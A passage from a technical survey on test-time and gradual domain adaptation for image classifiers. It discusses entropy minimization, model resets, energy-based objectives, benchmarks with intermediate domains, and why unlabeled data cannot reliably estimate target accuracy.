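These results show that resetting stops the damage in time, but they don't show that it preserves the clusters. Between resets, nothing keeps the features near the source averages. A penalty on parameter changes isn't a reliable substitute either. With a vision transformer at medium difficulty, EATA reached only 38.5%, below the unadapted model's 42.0%, while resetting reached 50.2%. Doubling the weight of EATA's penalty lowered its accuracy to 16.5%. In a run without resets, the parameters grew steadily, but the growth became obvious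 only after the model had collapsed, so tracking their size gives little warning.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) criticizes fixed reset schedules because accuracy drops sharply after each reset and the chosen interval may not suit every case. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) reports that a method that regulates how far the model moves from its starting point had lower errors than RDumb at every reset frequency tested.

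Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, instead reset when predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes. They average the class scores over a batch, convert the averages to probabilities and compute the entropy. If the entropy falls below its running average, they reset the layers nearest the output, and more layers if the drop is larger. On the hard version of the benchmark, this signal had an absolute correlation of 0.88 with accuracy, and the complete method improved on the best earlier result by 44%. Prediction bias is thus a useful warning of late failure, even if it isn't the original cause.

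### Entropy and energy

Another reply changes the objective so that predictions become confident only as the inputs also come to look typical to the model. The measure of typicality is energy, which depends on the class scores z:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

*TEA* (2023) uses an energy E(x) to turn a classifier into a model of its inputs, with density p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, where the constant Z makes the total probability one. Inputs with lower energy are more likely under this model.

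Entropy and energy are closely related. With z̄ again standing for the average score weighted by probability, the earlier formula that splits entropy into two parts becomes

H = −z̄ − E

As entropy approaches zero, energy approaches minus the highest score. But entropy depends only on the differences between scores, whereas energy also depends on their level. Scores of 1 and 0 have an entropy of 0.58 and an energy of −1.31. Changing them to 3 and 0 lowers both, to 0.19 and −3.05. Changing them to 0 and −3 instead also lowers the entropy to 0.19 but raises the energy to −0.05, so the model becomes more confident about the input even though its energy makes it look less typical.

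In 2025, Park, Won and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Entropy in Test-Time Adaptation* that entropy and energy should fall together, and that entropy minimization alone doesn't ensure this. This must be because inputs share parameters. If each input's scores could change independently, a small step down the entropy gradient would never raise the energy, because it raises the scores of likely classes and lowers those of unlikely ones. But an update driven by other inputs can lower all of an input's scores, which raises its energy.

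Simply minimizing energy wouldn't work. Adding 1 to every class score lowers the energy of every possible input by 1, but Z grows to match and no input becomes more likely. Park and colleagues' method, ReTTA, therefore combines three terms:

1. The entropy of the predictions.
2. A term that depends on how energy changes when the input changes slightly. Adding a constant to all scores doesn't affect it, and it avoids both computing Z and generating artificial images.
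3. A hard pseudo-label loss, which pushes each prediction toward its most probable class.

*Rethinking Entropy in Test-Time Adaptation* reports higher accuracy than earlier entropy- and energy-based methods across a range of shifts, though some of the gain may come from the pseudo-label term. *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025) also replaces entropy minimization with an energy-based objective. In its experiments, entropy minimization raised confidence faster under more severe shifts, while the energy-based method kept confidence stable and reduced calibration error as adaptation continued.

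Neither result shows that the clusters stay near the source classes, and low energy doesn't guarantee it. If the head has no offsets and an input's class scores are 3 and 0, doubling the length of its features changes the scores to 6 and 0. Energy falls from −3.05 to −6.00, so the input counts as more typical, although its features may now be much farther from the source average.

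## What experiments with intermediate domains show

The margin theorem guarantees a low error only for very short steps and a nearly perfect source classifier, so experiments are needed to find out whether gradual self-training works under ordinary conditions. Kumar and colleagues ran the first such tests on two image datasets that later studies adopted.

### Yearbook portraits and rotating digits

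Portraits contains yearbook photographs of American high school seniors, which the network classifies by gender. The labeled source is 2,000 photographs from 1905 to 1935 and the target is 2,000 from 1969 to 1973, with 14,000 unlabeled ones from the years between. In rotating MNIST, the source digits are rotated by 0 to 5 degrees, the target digits by 55 to 60, and the intermediate ones by angles in between. Each image appears at only one angle, so the network can't train on the same image at different angles. A third dataset has two Gaussian classes in 100 dimensions, and the classes' centers and spreads change over ten intermediate domains.

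Kumar and colleagues compared self-training on the target alone, on all the unlabeled data at once, and on one domain after another. In each round, they discarded the 10% of inputs on which the model was least confident.

| Method | Gaussians | Rotating MNIST | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 47.7% | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the target | 49.6% | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all data at once | 92.5% | 38.0% | 78.9% |
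| Gradual self-training | 98.8% | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The last two methods use the same unlabeled inputs, so the difference between them comes from the order of those inputs. That difference is 50 points on the digits but only 5 on Portraits. The networks were 97% to 98% accurate on new images from their source domains, so gradual self-training recovered about 85% of the lost accuracy on the digits but less than 40% on Portraits.

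The same experiments tested the claim that self-training needs regularization to move the boundary. Kumar and colleagues trained a network on the source data without regularization, then self-trained it with or without dropout (which randomly disables features during training) and batch normalization. On rotating MNIST, accuracy was 83.8% with both and 45.8% with neither. On Portraits, it was 82.6% and 76.5%. Their introduction gives the MNIST drop as 88% to 46%, but the 88% comes from the main experiment, where the source network was already regularized.

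More data hardly narrowed the accuracy gap between training with and without regularization. With 2,000 digits turning three degrees at a time, accuracy was 93.1% with regularization and 55.7% without. With 20,000 digits, the figures were 87.4% and 55.1%. This fits the theory, in which the need for regularization does not depend on sample size. However, batch normalization also recenters the features on each new domain, so part of the benefit may come from alignment. The experiment switched batch normalization and dropout on and off together, so it can't separate their effects.

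Soft pseudo-labels lowered accuracy to 44.1% on the digits and 80.1% on Portraits. These results are weak evidence about entropy minimization, which doesn't hold the old probabilities fixed.

### Adding target images instead of turning them

In the most informative control, Kumar and colleagues kept the source and target digits but replaced the intermediate rotations with mixtures of the two. The share of target digits rose from 5% to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points, so consecutive domains were 95% alike. Gradual self-training reached 33.5% accuracy, compared with 33.0% for self-training on the target alone and 87.9% for gradual self-training with real intermediate rotations.

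Mixing fails because no individual digit rotates gradually. Each one is either nearly upright or turned by more than 55 degrees, and the starting classifier misclassifies most of the turned ones, however few there are. The two-Gaussian example with a shift of +2.5 fails the same way. From the first mixture of source and target inputs onward, the density at the threshold increases to the right, so entropy minimization moves the threshold left and ends in the same collapse as after a single jump.

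The control also shows that the farthest any input has to move in a step matters, because a small average movement is not enough for self-training to work. The farthest movement, which the margin theorem uses, is about 55 degrees in every step. The average movement, which the later bound by Wang, Li and Zhao can use, is small, and by that measure no path from source to target is shorter than mixing.

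### Finding an order in unsorted data

There may be plenty of unlabeled data from between the source and target but no dates or angles to sort it by. *Gradual Domain Adaptation without Indexed Intermediate Domains* (Chen and Chao, 2021) proposes a method called IDOL for this case. IDOL first roughly scores each input's position between source and target, for instance with a network trained to tell domains apart, then ranks the inputs by score and splits the ranking into domains. It then adjusts the domains so that each one preserves the information needed to classify the one before it.

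Gradual self-training with a discovered order of the intermediate domains reached 87.5% accuracy on rotating MNIST and 85.5% on Portraits, about as good as Kumar and colleagues' results with the true order. The year of a photograph is only a rough guide to its style, which may be why a discovered order can work about as well as ordering by year.

Sorting the digits by the classifier's confidence gave an accuracy of 45.5%, while sorting them by a distance between inputs gave 72.4%. Regrouping raised these to 62.5% and 82.4%. Confidence seems to be a poor guide to rotation, just as it was to how corrupted a single microscope image was.

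### Generating the missing steps

If there are no intermediate data at all, an algorithm can try to construct them. He and colleagues do this with optimal transport, which pairs source and target inputs so that the total cost of moving one set onto the other is as small as possible. Their method, GOAT, works on the features of an early layer:

1. It computes the pairing between source and target features.
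2. It places a new point part of the way along the straight line between the two members of each pair, for example a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way.
3. It runs gradual self-training on these sets of points in order.

When some real intermediate domains exist, GOAT generates additional steps between them. The table shows accuracy before and after adding these steps, using the best number of steps in each case. Rotated MNIST here turns the digits by 45 degrees. Color-Shift MNIST adds a constant to every pixel. Cover Type predicts the kind of forest at a location from 54 measurements, with locations sorted by distance to water.

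| Dataset | No real intermediate domains | Four real intermediate domains |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 50.3% → 48.5% | 75.5% → 86.4% |
| Color-Shift MNIST | 40.5% → 79.1% | 77.4% → 91.8% |
| Portraits | 73.3% → 74.2% | 82.0% → 83.6% |
| Cover Type | 63.0% → 66.5% | 67.7% → 69.7% |

Generated intermediate domains fully replaced real ones only on Color-Shift MNIST, where the shift is a straight line in pixel space. Averaging a digit with a brighter copy gives a digit of medium brightness, but averaging it with a copy rotated by 45 degrees gives a faint double exposure. Interpolating features instead of pixels reduces this problem but evidently doesn't remove it. With four real intermediate domains, neighboring domains are only nine degrees apart, so their strokes mostly overlap and a straight line approximates the rotation between them well. Generated domains therefore worked best on rotations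 when real intermediate domains were also available.

The pairing also has to match examples of the same class. With two real intermediate domains on Rotated MNIST, random pairing did not meaningfully improve on plain gradual self-training. Optimal transport did almost as well as pairing each digit with its own rotated copy, which suggests that most of its pairs joined digits of the same class.

When the steps between domains are long, optimal transport can match clusters to the wrong classes. Suppose ten classes form tight clusters evenly spaced around a circle, 36 degrees apart, and the shift rotates them all by 24 degrees. Each cluster is now 24 degrees from its own old position but only 12 degrees from a neighbor's, so optimal transport pairs it with the neighbor. Every generated domain then has ten tight clusters with clear gaps, but self-training ends with every label wrong. Three steps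 of eight degrees through real intermediate domains would have avoided this.

A change in class frequencies causes a different failure. Suppose two classes are equally common in the source and neither cluster moves, but one class shrinks to 10% of the target. Optimal transport must then pair 40% of source inputs with target inputs from the other class, and the midpoints of those pairs fill the gap between the clusters.

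*Gradual Domain Adaptation in the Wild* (2021) instead pairs source examples with target examples predicted to have the same label, interpolates between their features, and keeps only the points with the most confident predictions. This keeps a class together if the predictions are right. If the model mistakes a dog for a cat, the method pairs it with a source cat, and the interpolated points fall between the dog and cat clusters. None of these experiments measured the clusters in the generated domains, so accuracy is the only evidence that the clusters stayed intact.

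### Learning how features move

FlowGDA, the method of Huang and colleagues, learns to move features from one real domain to the next instead of generating intermediate domains. For a feature vector z₀ from the current domain and z₁ from the next, a network takes the point (1 − t)z₀ + t·z₁ as input and is trained to predict the velocity z₁ − z₀. The method pairs inputs by their position in two batches, so many pairs combine different classes. A second loss counteracts this by moving labeled source features toward the current domain and penalizing the source classifier's errors on them. Removing that loss lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 2.8 points across four datasets.

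Huang and colleagues also tested where to place a single intermediate domain. The source digits were upright, the target digits were rotated by 60 degrees, and one set of unlabeled digits was rotated to an angle in between. Accuracy was highest and most stable when that angle was near 30 degrees. It was lower when the angle was close to either end, and lowest with no intermediate domain. The margin theorem also gives its best bound at the midpoint, because its penalty for a step grows faster than the step's length. A bound that only added up the lengths would be the same for every angle along the path.

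An intermediate domain doesn't always help, though. On Cover Type, FlowGDA's accuracy fell from 71.6% with no intermediate domains to 69.2% with one, then rose to between 74.7% and 76.1% with two or more.

The order mattered here too. On Portraits, FlowGDA reached 87.6% accuracy with six intermediate domains in the right order, 85.4% with neighbors swapped, 81.7% in random order and 79.8% in reverse. It reached 80.9% with no intermediate domains, so adding them in random order gained only 0.8 points. Skipping the early transitions lowered accuracy more than skipping the late ones (83.1% versus 86.1%), as one would expect if early mistakes carry over into later pseudo-labels.

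### Changing the weights instead of the data

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation*, smooth each transition by adding two self-training losses:

loss = (1 − ϱ)·(loss on the current domain) + ϱ·(loss on the next domain)

In STDW, the weight ϱ rises from 0 to 1 in equal increments, and the model produces new pseudo-labels for every batch. STDW resembles the target-mixing control because the weights change gradually but no input lies between the two domains.

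Its results agree with that control. With only source digits and digits turned by 45 degrees, dividing the change in weight into more increments raised accuracy from 81.5% to 83.6%. Adding one real intermediate domain raised it to 95.9%. A separate comparison of schedules was more favorable to reweighting. Accuracy rose from 83.3% to 88.1%, still well below the 95.9% reached with one real intermediate domain.

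### The shared benchmark

The table combines the results that Huang and colleagues and Wang, Cao and colleagues list for the main methods:

| Method | Rotated MNIST | Color-Shift MNIST | Portraits | Cover Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual self-training | 83.8% | 74.0% | 82.6% | 73.5% |
| Finding an order (IDOL) | 87.5% | 78.3% | 85.5% | 72.1% |
| Optimal transport (GOAT) | 86.4% | 91.8% | 83.6% | 69.9% |
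| Reweighting (STDW) | 97.6% | 98.3% | 87.1% | 74.2% |
| Learned flows (FlowGDA) | 97.0% | 99.2% | 87.6% | 76.1% |

This comparison is not controlled. The 83.8% for gradual self-training matches Kumar and colleagues' regularization experiment, which rotated digits by up to 60 degrees. GOAT's 86.4% is for 45 degrees, and He and colleagues measured only 75.5% for gradual self-training on that task. Wang and Huang (2025), in *GDO*, an earlier version of the reweighting method, also use 45 degrees but list the same 83.8%. The networks also differ. STDW's 87.1% on Portraits is higher than the maximum of 86.1% in its own detailed results, which Wang and Huang also report.

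On the digits, FlowGDA reached 92.6% without any intermediate domains, so they also contribute little to its lead there. The labeled source data it uses throughout may contribute more than gradual adaptation does.

### Gradual adaptation at test time

Tent adapts to test images as they arrive, without source data. Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2022), in *Introducing Intermediate Domains for Effective Self-Training during Test-Time*, instead use stored source images to build an intermediate domain for each batch. One version blends a source image with the test image whose predicted probabilities are most similar, to limit mixing between classes. The other redraws source images in the style of the test images by matching the average and spread of each feature channel. Both keep the source labels, so the first part of the update uses no pseudo-labels. The model then self-trains on the test images.

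Wang, Cao and colleagues compared the blending version with other methods at severity 5. In the rows with intermediate data, the model passed through four milder versions of each corruption first:

| Method | Real intermediate data | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | No | 56.5% | 53.6% |
| Gradual self-training | No | 59.8% | 61.6% |
| Gradual self-training | Yes | 71.9% | 66.7% |
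| New normalization statistics | No | 79.6% | 64.6% |
| Tent, without resets | No | 79.3% | 39.1% |
| Blending with source images | No | 84.4% | 71.1% |
| STDW | No | 81.0% | 68.0% |
| STDW | Yes | 84.5% | 74.2% |

Training on milder versions of the same corruption improves the accuracy of self-training by 12 points on CIFAR-10-C and 5 on CIFAR-100-C. On CIFAR-10-C, however, gradual self-training with all the milder versions was less accurate than recomputing the normalization statistics, which requires no intermediate data or pseudo-labels. Much of the error that gradual self-training corrected there may therefore come from a displacement that a simpler method can remove.

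GOAT stayed within 0.2 points of the unadapted model on both benchmarks, however many intermediate domains it used. GOAT self-trains on the intermediate domains it generates, so this small difference suggests that the updates barely changed the model. The result is therefore weak evidence against generated domains in general.

The comparison doesn't show whether entropy minimization benefits from gradual shifts, because Tent was tested on each corruption at full strength. On CIFAR-100-C, its error rose from 37% on the first corruption to 90% on the last. Slow change alone might not have prevented this, since Tent also collapsed in Press and colleagues' long runs with slowly changing corruptions. But those runs didn't begin with milder corruptions, so they mainly test resistance to drift.

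In the two-Gaussian example, entropy minimization recovers over five small shifts but collapses under one large shift, which gives reason to expect intermediate domains to help. A direct test would use Tent to adapt one copy of a model from severity 1 to severity 5 of a single corruption and another copy at severity 5 alone, with the same number of updates, and subtract the effect of new normalization statistics from both results. Severe fog on the ResNet-50 that collapsed would be a good place to start.

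### From rotations to natural shifts

Four studies measured the same kind of method with and without real intermediate domains. Each cell gives target accuracy without them and then with the largest number tested:

| Study | Rotated digits | Portraits | Cover Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 33.0% → 87.9% | 76.9% → 83.8% | |
| He and colleagues, plain self-training | 50.3% → 75.5% | 73.3% → 82.0% | 63.0% → 67.7% |
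| Wang, Cao and colleagues | 81.5% → 96.9% | 83.7% → 85.3% | 69.7% → 73.1% |
| Huang and colleagues | 92.6% → 97.0% | 80.9% → 87.6% | 71.6% → 76.1% |

On the digits, the gain from using intermediate domains shrinks from 55 points to 4 as direct adaptation improves, so the large early gain partly reflects a weak baseline. On the photographs and forest data, the gains are smaller, between 2 and 9 points, but they appear in every study. Intermediate domains therefore help with natural shifts, but much of the accuracy loss remains. The best result on Portraits is still ten points below the accuracy on the source years.

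One likely reason is that a rotation moves every digit in the same way, while hairstyles and clothing change differently for each group and at uneven speeds. Some features that separated the classes in 1920 may also have stopped doing so by 1970, and more steps would not restore that separation. Training a new head with labels for each decade would show how much of the remaining error comes from this loss.

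Some natural shifts have a usable path of intermediate domains. Marsden and colleagues built CarlaTTA to study such shifts under controlled conditions, using simulated drives in which day turns to night or clear weather to fog or rain. Engineers can sometimes construct the path themselves. In *Transfer learning via interpolating structures*, Dardeno, Hughes and colleagues (2026) transferred a classifier from a simplified model of a bridge to one of an aeroplane through a chain of simulated structures. This was sometimes more accurate than direct transfer, although they also used any labels available along the way. Some simulated structures of this kind would be impossible to build, but each is a valid member of one family of models with adjustable geometry and materials, whereas the average of two images may not be meaningful.

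A change of hospital may have no comparable intermediate domain. Two laboratories with different stains and scanners don't produce slides that fall between the two styles, and gradually adding the new hospital's slides to the old ones would repeat the control that failed on the digits.

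## Checking the condition without labels

Before running entropy minimization on a new target, a practitioner usually has only the starting classifier, the unlabeled inputs and perhaps some source data. They have to use these to check the cluster view's conditions: a gap separates the classes, the starting classifier is mostly right within each cluster, and its errors lie near the boundary.

Unlabeled data can give direct evidence only about gaps between clusters, and a high silhouette score doesn't guarantee that there is a gap or that the clusters match the classes. A check without labels can only infer whether predictions are right and where the wrong ones lie, because both depend on the true labels.

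### Confidence as distance from the boundary

The easiest signal to obtain is the model's own confidence. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) point out in *MANO* that when the classifier head has no offsets, the size of a class score is proportional to the features' distance from that class's boundary. If most predictions are confident, few features lie near a boundary, which suggests that the boundaries run through the gaps between clusters.

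Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, turn confidence into an accuracy estimate in two steps:

1. On labeled source data, they find the confidence threshold at which the share of predictions below it equals the error rate.
2. They estimate the target error as the share of target predictions below the same threshold.

In their experiments, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. The two-Gaussian example shows how it can fail. The table also includes two signals discussed below: the share of predictions that change during entropy minimization and the share of inputs that the starting classifier assigns to the right-hand class.

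| Shift | Entropy minimization | Error at the start | Error estimated from confidence | Predictions that change | Assigned to the right-hand class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0% | 50% |
| +1 | Recovers | 8.0% | 5.1% | 7.9% | 58% |
| +1.9 | Recovers | 23.0% | 8.1% | 23.0% | 73% |
| +2.1 | Collapses | 27.0% | 8.1% | 23.0% | 77% |
| +2.5 | Collapses | 34.6% | 7.2% | 15.4% | 85% |
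| +4 | Collapses | 48.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 99% |

After a shift of +4, the confidence estimate and average entropy are both lower than with no shift, because the boundary lies in a sparse region on the wrong side of a cluster. Confidence also can't distinguish the shifts of +1.9 and +2.1, which have opposite outcomes.

Real networks can fail just as badly. On a set of deliberately obfuscated images, Press and colleagues found that average confidence differed from accuracy by 99.9 percentage points, so the model must have been almost fully confident and almost always wrong.

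In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) use uncertainty more cautiously. Their method raises an alarm when an adapting model's error exceeds its error on the source data by more than a chosen tolerance. Their lower bound on the adapting model's error is roughly the share of target predictions that are uncertain minus the share of source predictions that were uncertain but correct. If these shares are 20% and 3%, the bound is about 17%. The method also allows for sampling error to limit the probability of a false alarm.

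The bound assumes that, on the target, the share of predictions that are uncertain but right exceeds its source value by at most the share that are confident but wrong. Checking this requires labels. Confident errors make the assumption easier to satisfy, so it holds after the shift of +4. The alarm still does not go off there, because few predictions are uncertain. An alarm is therefore evidence of a problem, but the absence of one is not evidence that the model is working.

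### Weighted Flips

In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press and colleagues propose a check called Weighted Flips, which uses adaptation itself as the test. If the features already form good clusters and the boundaries run between them, entropy minimization should change few predictions. The method has four steps:

1. Record the starting classifier's predictions and confidence on 1,000 target images.
2. Adapt the model for 1,000 steps with RDumb.
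3. Find the images whose predicted class has changed, and add up their starting confidence percentiles. A changed prediction at the 90th percentile counts as 0.9, and one at the 10th percentile as 0.1.
4. Convert the sum x into an estimated accuracy, in percent, with the function f(x) = 0.00036x² − 0.32x + 75.66.

For example, suppose 200 predictions change and their average percentile is 0.4. The sum is 80, and the estimated accuracy is 2.3 − 25.6 + 75.66, or about 52.4%. If the same number of changes came from more confident predictions, with an average percentile of 0.7, the sum would be 140 and the estimate 37.9%.

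Press and colleagues fitted this function to labeled results on clean ImageNet images and the ImageNet-C corruptions set aside for tuning. Across 23 datasets, its average error was 5.75 percentage points, compared with 8.17 for the next best method, which compares source and target predictions using optimal transport. The optimal transport method was more accurate on all four collections of ordinary corruptions, so the advantage of Weighted Flips came from other kinds of shift. The largest errors for Weighted Flips were 21.6 points on ImageNet-A and 18.1 on NINCO, which contains classes that are not in ImageNet. The function also worked for other networks without refitting, with average errors of 2.7 to 6.8 points on ten of the datasets.

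Weighted Flips estimates the accuracy of the starting classifier, not whether adaptation improved it. In the two-Gaussian example, adaptation changes 23.0% of predictions whether the shift is +1.9 or +2.1. About 95% of the changes are corrections at +1.9, while practically all of them are new mistakes at +2.1. At +4, adaptation changes only 1.1% of predictions, because most of the misclassified cluster is already far from the threshold. A low count can therefore mean either that the clusters have the right labels or that a whole cluster has the wrong one.

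### Agreement between models

Another approach compares the predictions of several models. If models trained on the same source data often disagree on the target, at least some of them must be making mistakes. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) turns this into an accuracy estimate:

1. For each pair of models, measure how often they predict the same class on source inputs and on target inputs.
2. Convert these shares with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and fit a straight line from source agreement to target agreement.
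3. Apply the same line to a model's source accuracy to estimate its target accuracy.

For example, Φ⁻¹ converts a source accuracy of 95% to 1.645. If the line has a slope of 0.75 and passes through the origin, the target value is 1.234, which corresponds to an accuracy of 89.1%.

The last step works only if accuracy follows the same line as agreement. *Agreement-on-the-Line* found that it did across many networks and shifts, but does not claim that it always does. Unlabeled data can show whether agreement follows a line, but not whether accuracy follows the same one.

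For some shifts, the relation is weak before adaptation. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared many networks on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise. Before Tent was applied, R², which is 1 for a perfect straight line, was 0.39 for accuracy and 0.18 for agreement. After Tent, both were 1.0, and the average error of the accuracy estimates fell from more than 10 points to 2.3. On tissue images from a new hospital, R² for accuracy rose from 0.33 to 0.97.

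The likely reason is that adaptation simplifies the shift in feature space. For a linear classifier w and two Gaussian classes centered at μ and −μ with covariance Σ, accuracy is

Φ(w·μ/√(wᵀΣw))

If the shift multiplies μ by α and all standard deviations by γ, the value inside Φ changes by a factor of α/γ for every classifier. Source and target accuracy then lie on a straight line after conversion with Φ⁻¹. In the noise experiment, Tent raised the average cosine between source and target class means from 0.69 to 0.99 and made the covariances more similar in shape. Replacing the normalization statistics alone had almost the same effect, so entropy minimization is probably not the main cause.

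A straight line doesn't mean that adaptation succeeded. With shot noise on ImageNet-C, source and target accuracy still differed by about 40 points after adaptation, even though the linear relation was strong. Agreement can also mislead if models make the same mistakes. For example, two models that collapse to the same class agree on every target input.

Even so, agreement and source accuracy can help with choices for which entropy is a very poor guide. Kim and colleagues tried to choose Tent's learning rate for the tissue images without target labels. Choosing by entropy gave a model 48.4 points less accurate than the best one, probably because a collapsed model has very low entropy. Choosing the adapted model with the highest source accuracy gave one only 1.1 points below the best. Selecting this way requires labeled source data, which many adaptation methods assume are unavailable.

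*AETTA* (2024) does not need source data because it compares an adapted model with copies of itself that have some features randomly disabled. The disagreement rate approximates the model's error if the copies meet an independence condition and the model's confidence is calibrated. Distribution shift often breaks calibration, and a collapsed model could agree with nearly all its copies even when its error is high.

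### The spread of predicted classes

The predicted-class distribution, shown in the last column of the table, separates the shifts of +1.9 and +2.1 more directly than any of these signals. When the classes are equally frequent, the outcome changes at the point where the classifier assigns 75% of inputs to the right-hand class and so misclassifies half of the left-hand class. The hospital and fog cases fit this pattern, since prediction bias was much larger before the runs that collapsed than before those that did not.

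Kang and Guo prove a related result for CLIP-like models. If every image in a batch has the same top class and the average entropy is H, the average probability of that class is at least e^(−H). An average entropy of 0.1 therefore implies an average probability of at least 90%, so lowering the entropy further pushes the batch toward collapse. But a batch that really contains only one class can also meet this condition, in which case the prediction is right.

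The warning therefore depends on knowing the true class frequencies. Nielen and colleagues could measure the bias because they had labels. Without them, a skewed target can cause two kinds of mistake in the two-Gaussian example:

- *A false alarm.* With centers at −1 and 3 and 90% of inputs in the right-hand class, the classifier assigns 91% of inputs to that class. This looks like severe bias, but as shown earlier, entropy minimization slightly lowers the error.
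- *A missed collapse.* With centers at 0.1 and 4.1 and 90% of inputs in the left-hand class, the classifier assigns only 59% to the right-hand class. Entropy minimization nevertheless collapses, and the error rises from 49% to 90%.

Sharma and Tapadiva found a similar failure in their August 2026 study of blood-cell images. They measured the spread of predicted classes by averaging the predicted probabilities over all target images and computing the entropy of the average. They then used it to choose among 15 networks, preferring the network with the most even spread. The table shows how far the chosen network's macro-F1 fell short of the best network's on the most strongly shifted dataset:

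| Mix of cells in the target | Choosing by spread | Choosing by source accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of each type | 0.002 | 0.162 |
| Similar to circulating blood | 0.290 | 0.151 |
| Mostly neutrophils | 0.372 | 0.139 |
| Few lymphocytes | 0.252 | 0.122 |

The spread was an almost perfect guide when all five cell types were equally common, but a worse guide than source accuracy for every skewed mix. Using more images did not fix this. If 80% of cells are neutrophils and each of the other four types makes up 5%, a perfect and fully confident classifier has a spread of 0.78. A classifier that guesses all five types equally often has the maximum spread of 1.61, so choosing the classifier with the larger spread would select the one that guesses.

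Sharma and Tapadiva tested choosing a network, not predicting collapse, but both uses depend on the same assumption about class frequencies. They also tested agreement between networks, but only on balanced data, where it worked well.

Kang and Guo try to reduce the problem by estimating class frequencies from how the model ranks the classes for each image, because the softmax exaggerates the bias in the probabilities. This makes the estimate less sensitive to overconfidence, but it can't fully separate bias from true frequencies, since a corruption can also distort the rankings by making the model put the same wrong class first for most images.

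### Why unlabeled data cannot settle the question

Neither entropy nor any other label-free signal can distinguish correctly named clusters from swapped ones. If the two classes in the unshifted two-Gaussian example traded places, the error would rise from 2.3% to 97.7%, but the inputs, confidence, flips, agreement and predicted-class shares would look the same. More unlabeled data wouldn't help, whereas one randomly chosen labeled input would identify the right case 97.7% of the time.

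Garg and colleagues prove more generally that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the target can be determined only if assumptions about the shift leave one possible labeling rule for the target. This holds even when the labeled source distribution and the distribution of target inputs are fully known. Assuming covariate shift is enough if every target input could also have occurred in the source, but corrupted images often could not have. In Kumar and colleagues' example with swapped labels, none of the target points occurs in the source, so knowing the source labels perfectly doesn't determine the target labels.

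Two common assumptions about the shift can also imply different error rates for the same data. Suppose the source contains two equally frequent Gaussian classes, centered at −1 and 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the target inputs follow a mixture of 90% the left-hand Gaussian and 10% the right-hand one. A collapsed classifier predicts the left-hand class for everything. If only the class frequencies have changed, its error is 10%. If the labeling rule p(y|x) has stayed the same, its error is 28%, because many inputs near the middle belong to the right-hand class.

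Each signal therefore depends on an assumption that unlabeled target data can't confirm:

| Signal | Part of the condition it bears on | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score | A gap exists | Clusters correspond to classes |
| Confidence | Errors lie near the boundary | The source threshold still gives the right error rate on the target |
| Weighted Flips | The boundary already lies in a gap | Flips and accuracy are related as they were on the corruptions used for fitting |
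| Agreement between models | The starting classifier is mostly right | Accuracy follows the same line as agreement |
| Disagreement with altered copies | The adapted model is mostly right | The copies meet the independence condition and confidence is calibrated |
| Predicted-class shares | The starting classifier is mostly right within each class | The true class frequencies are known |
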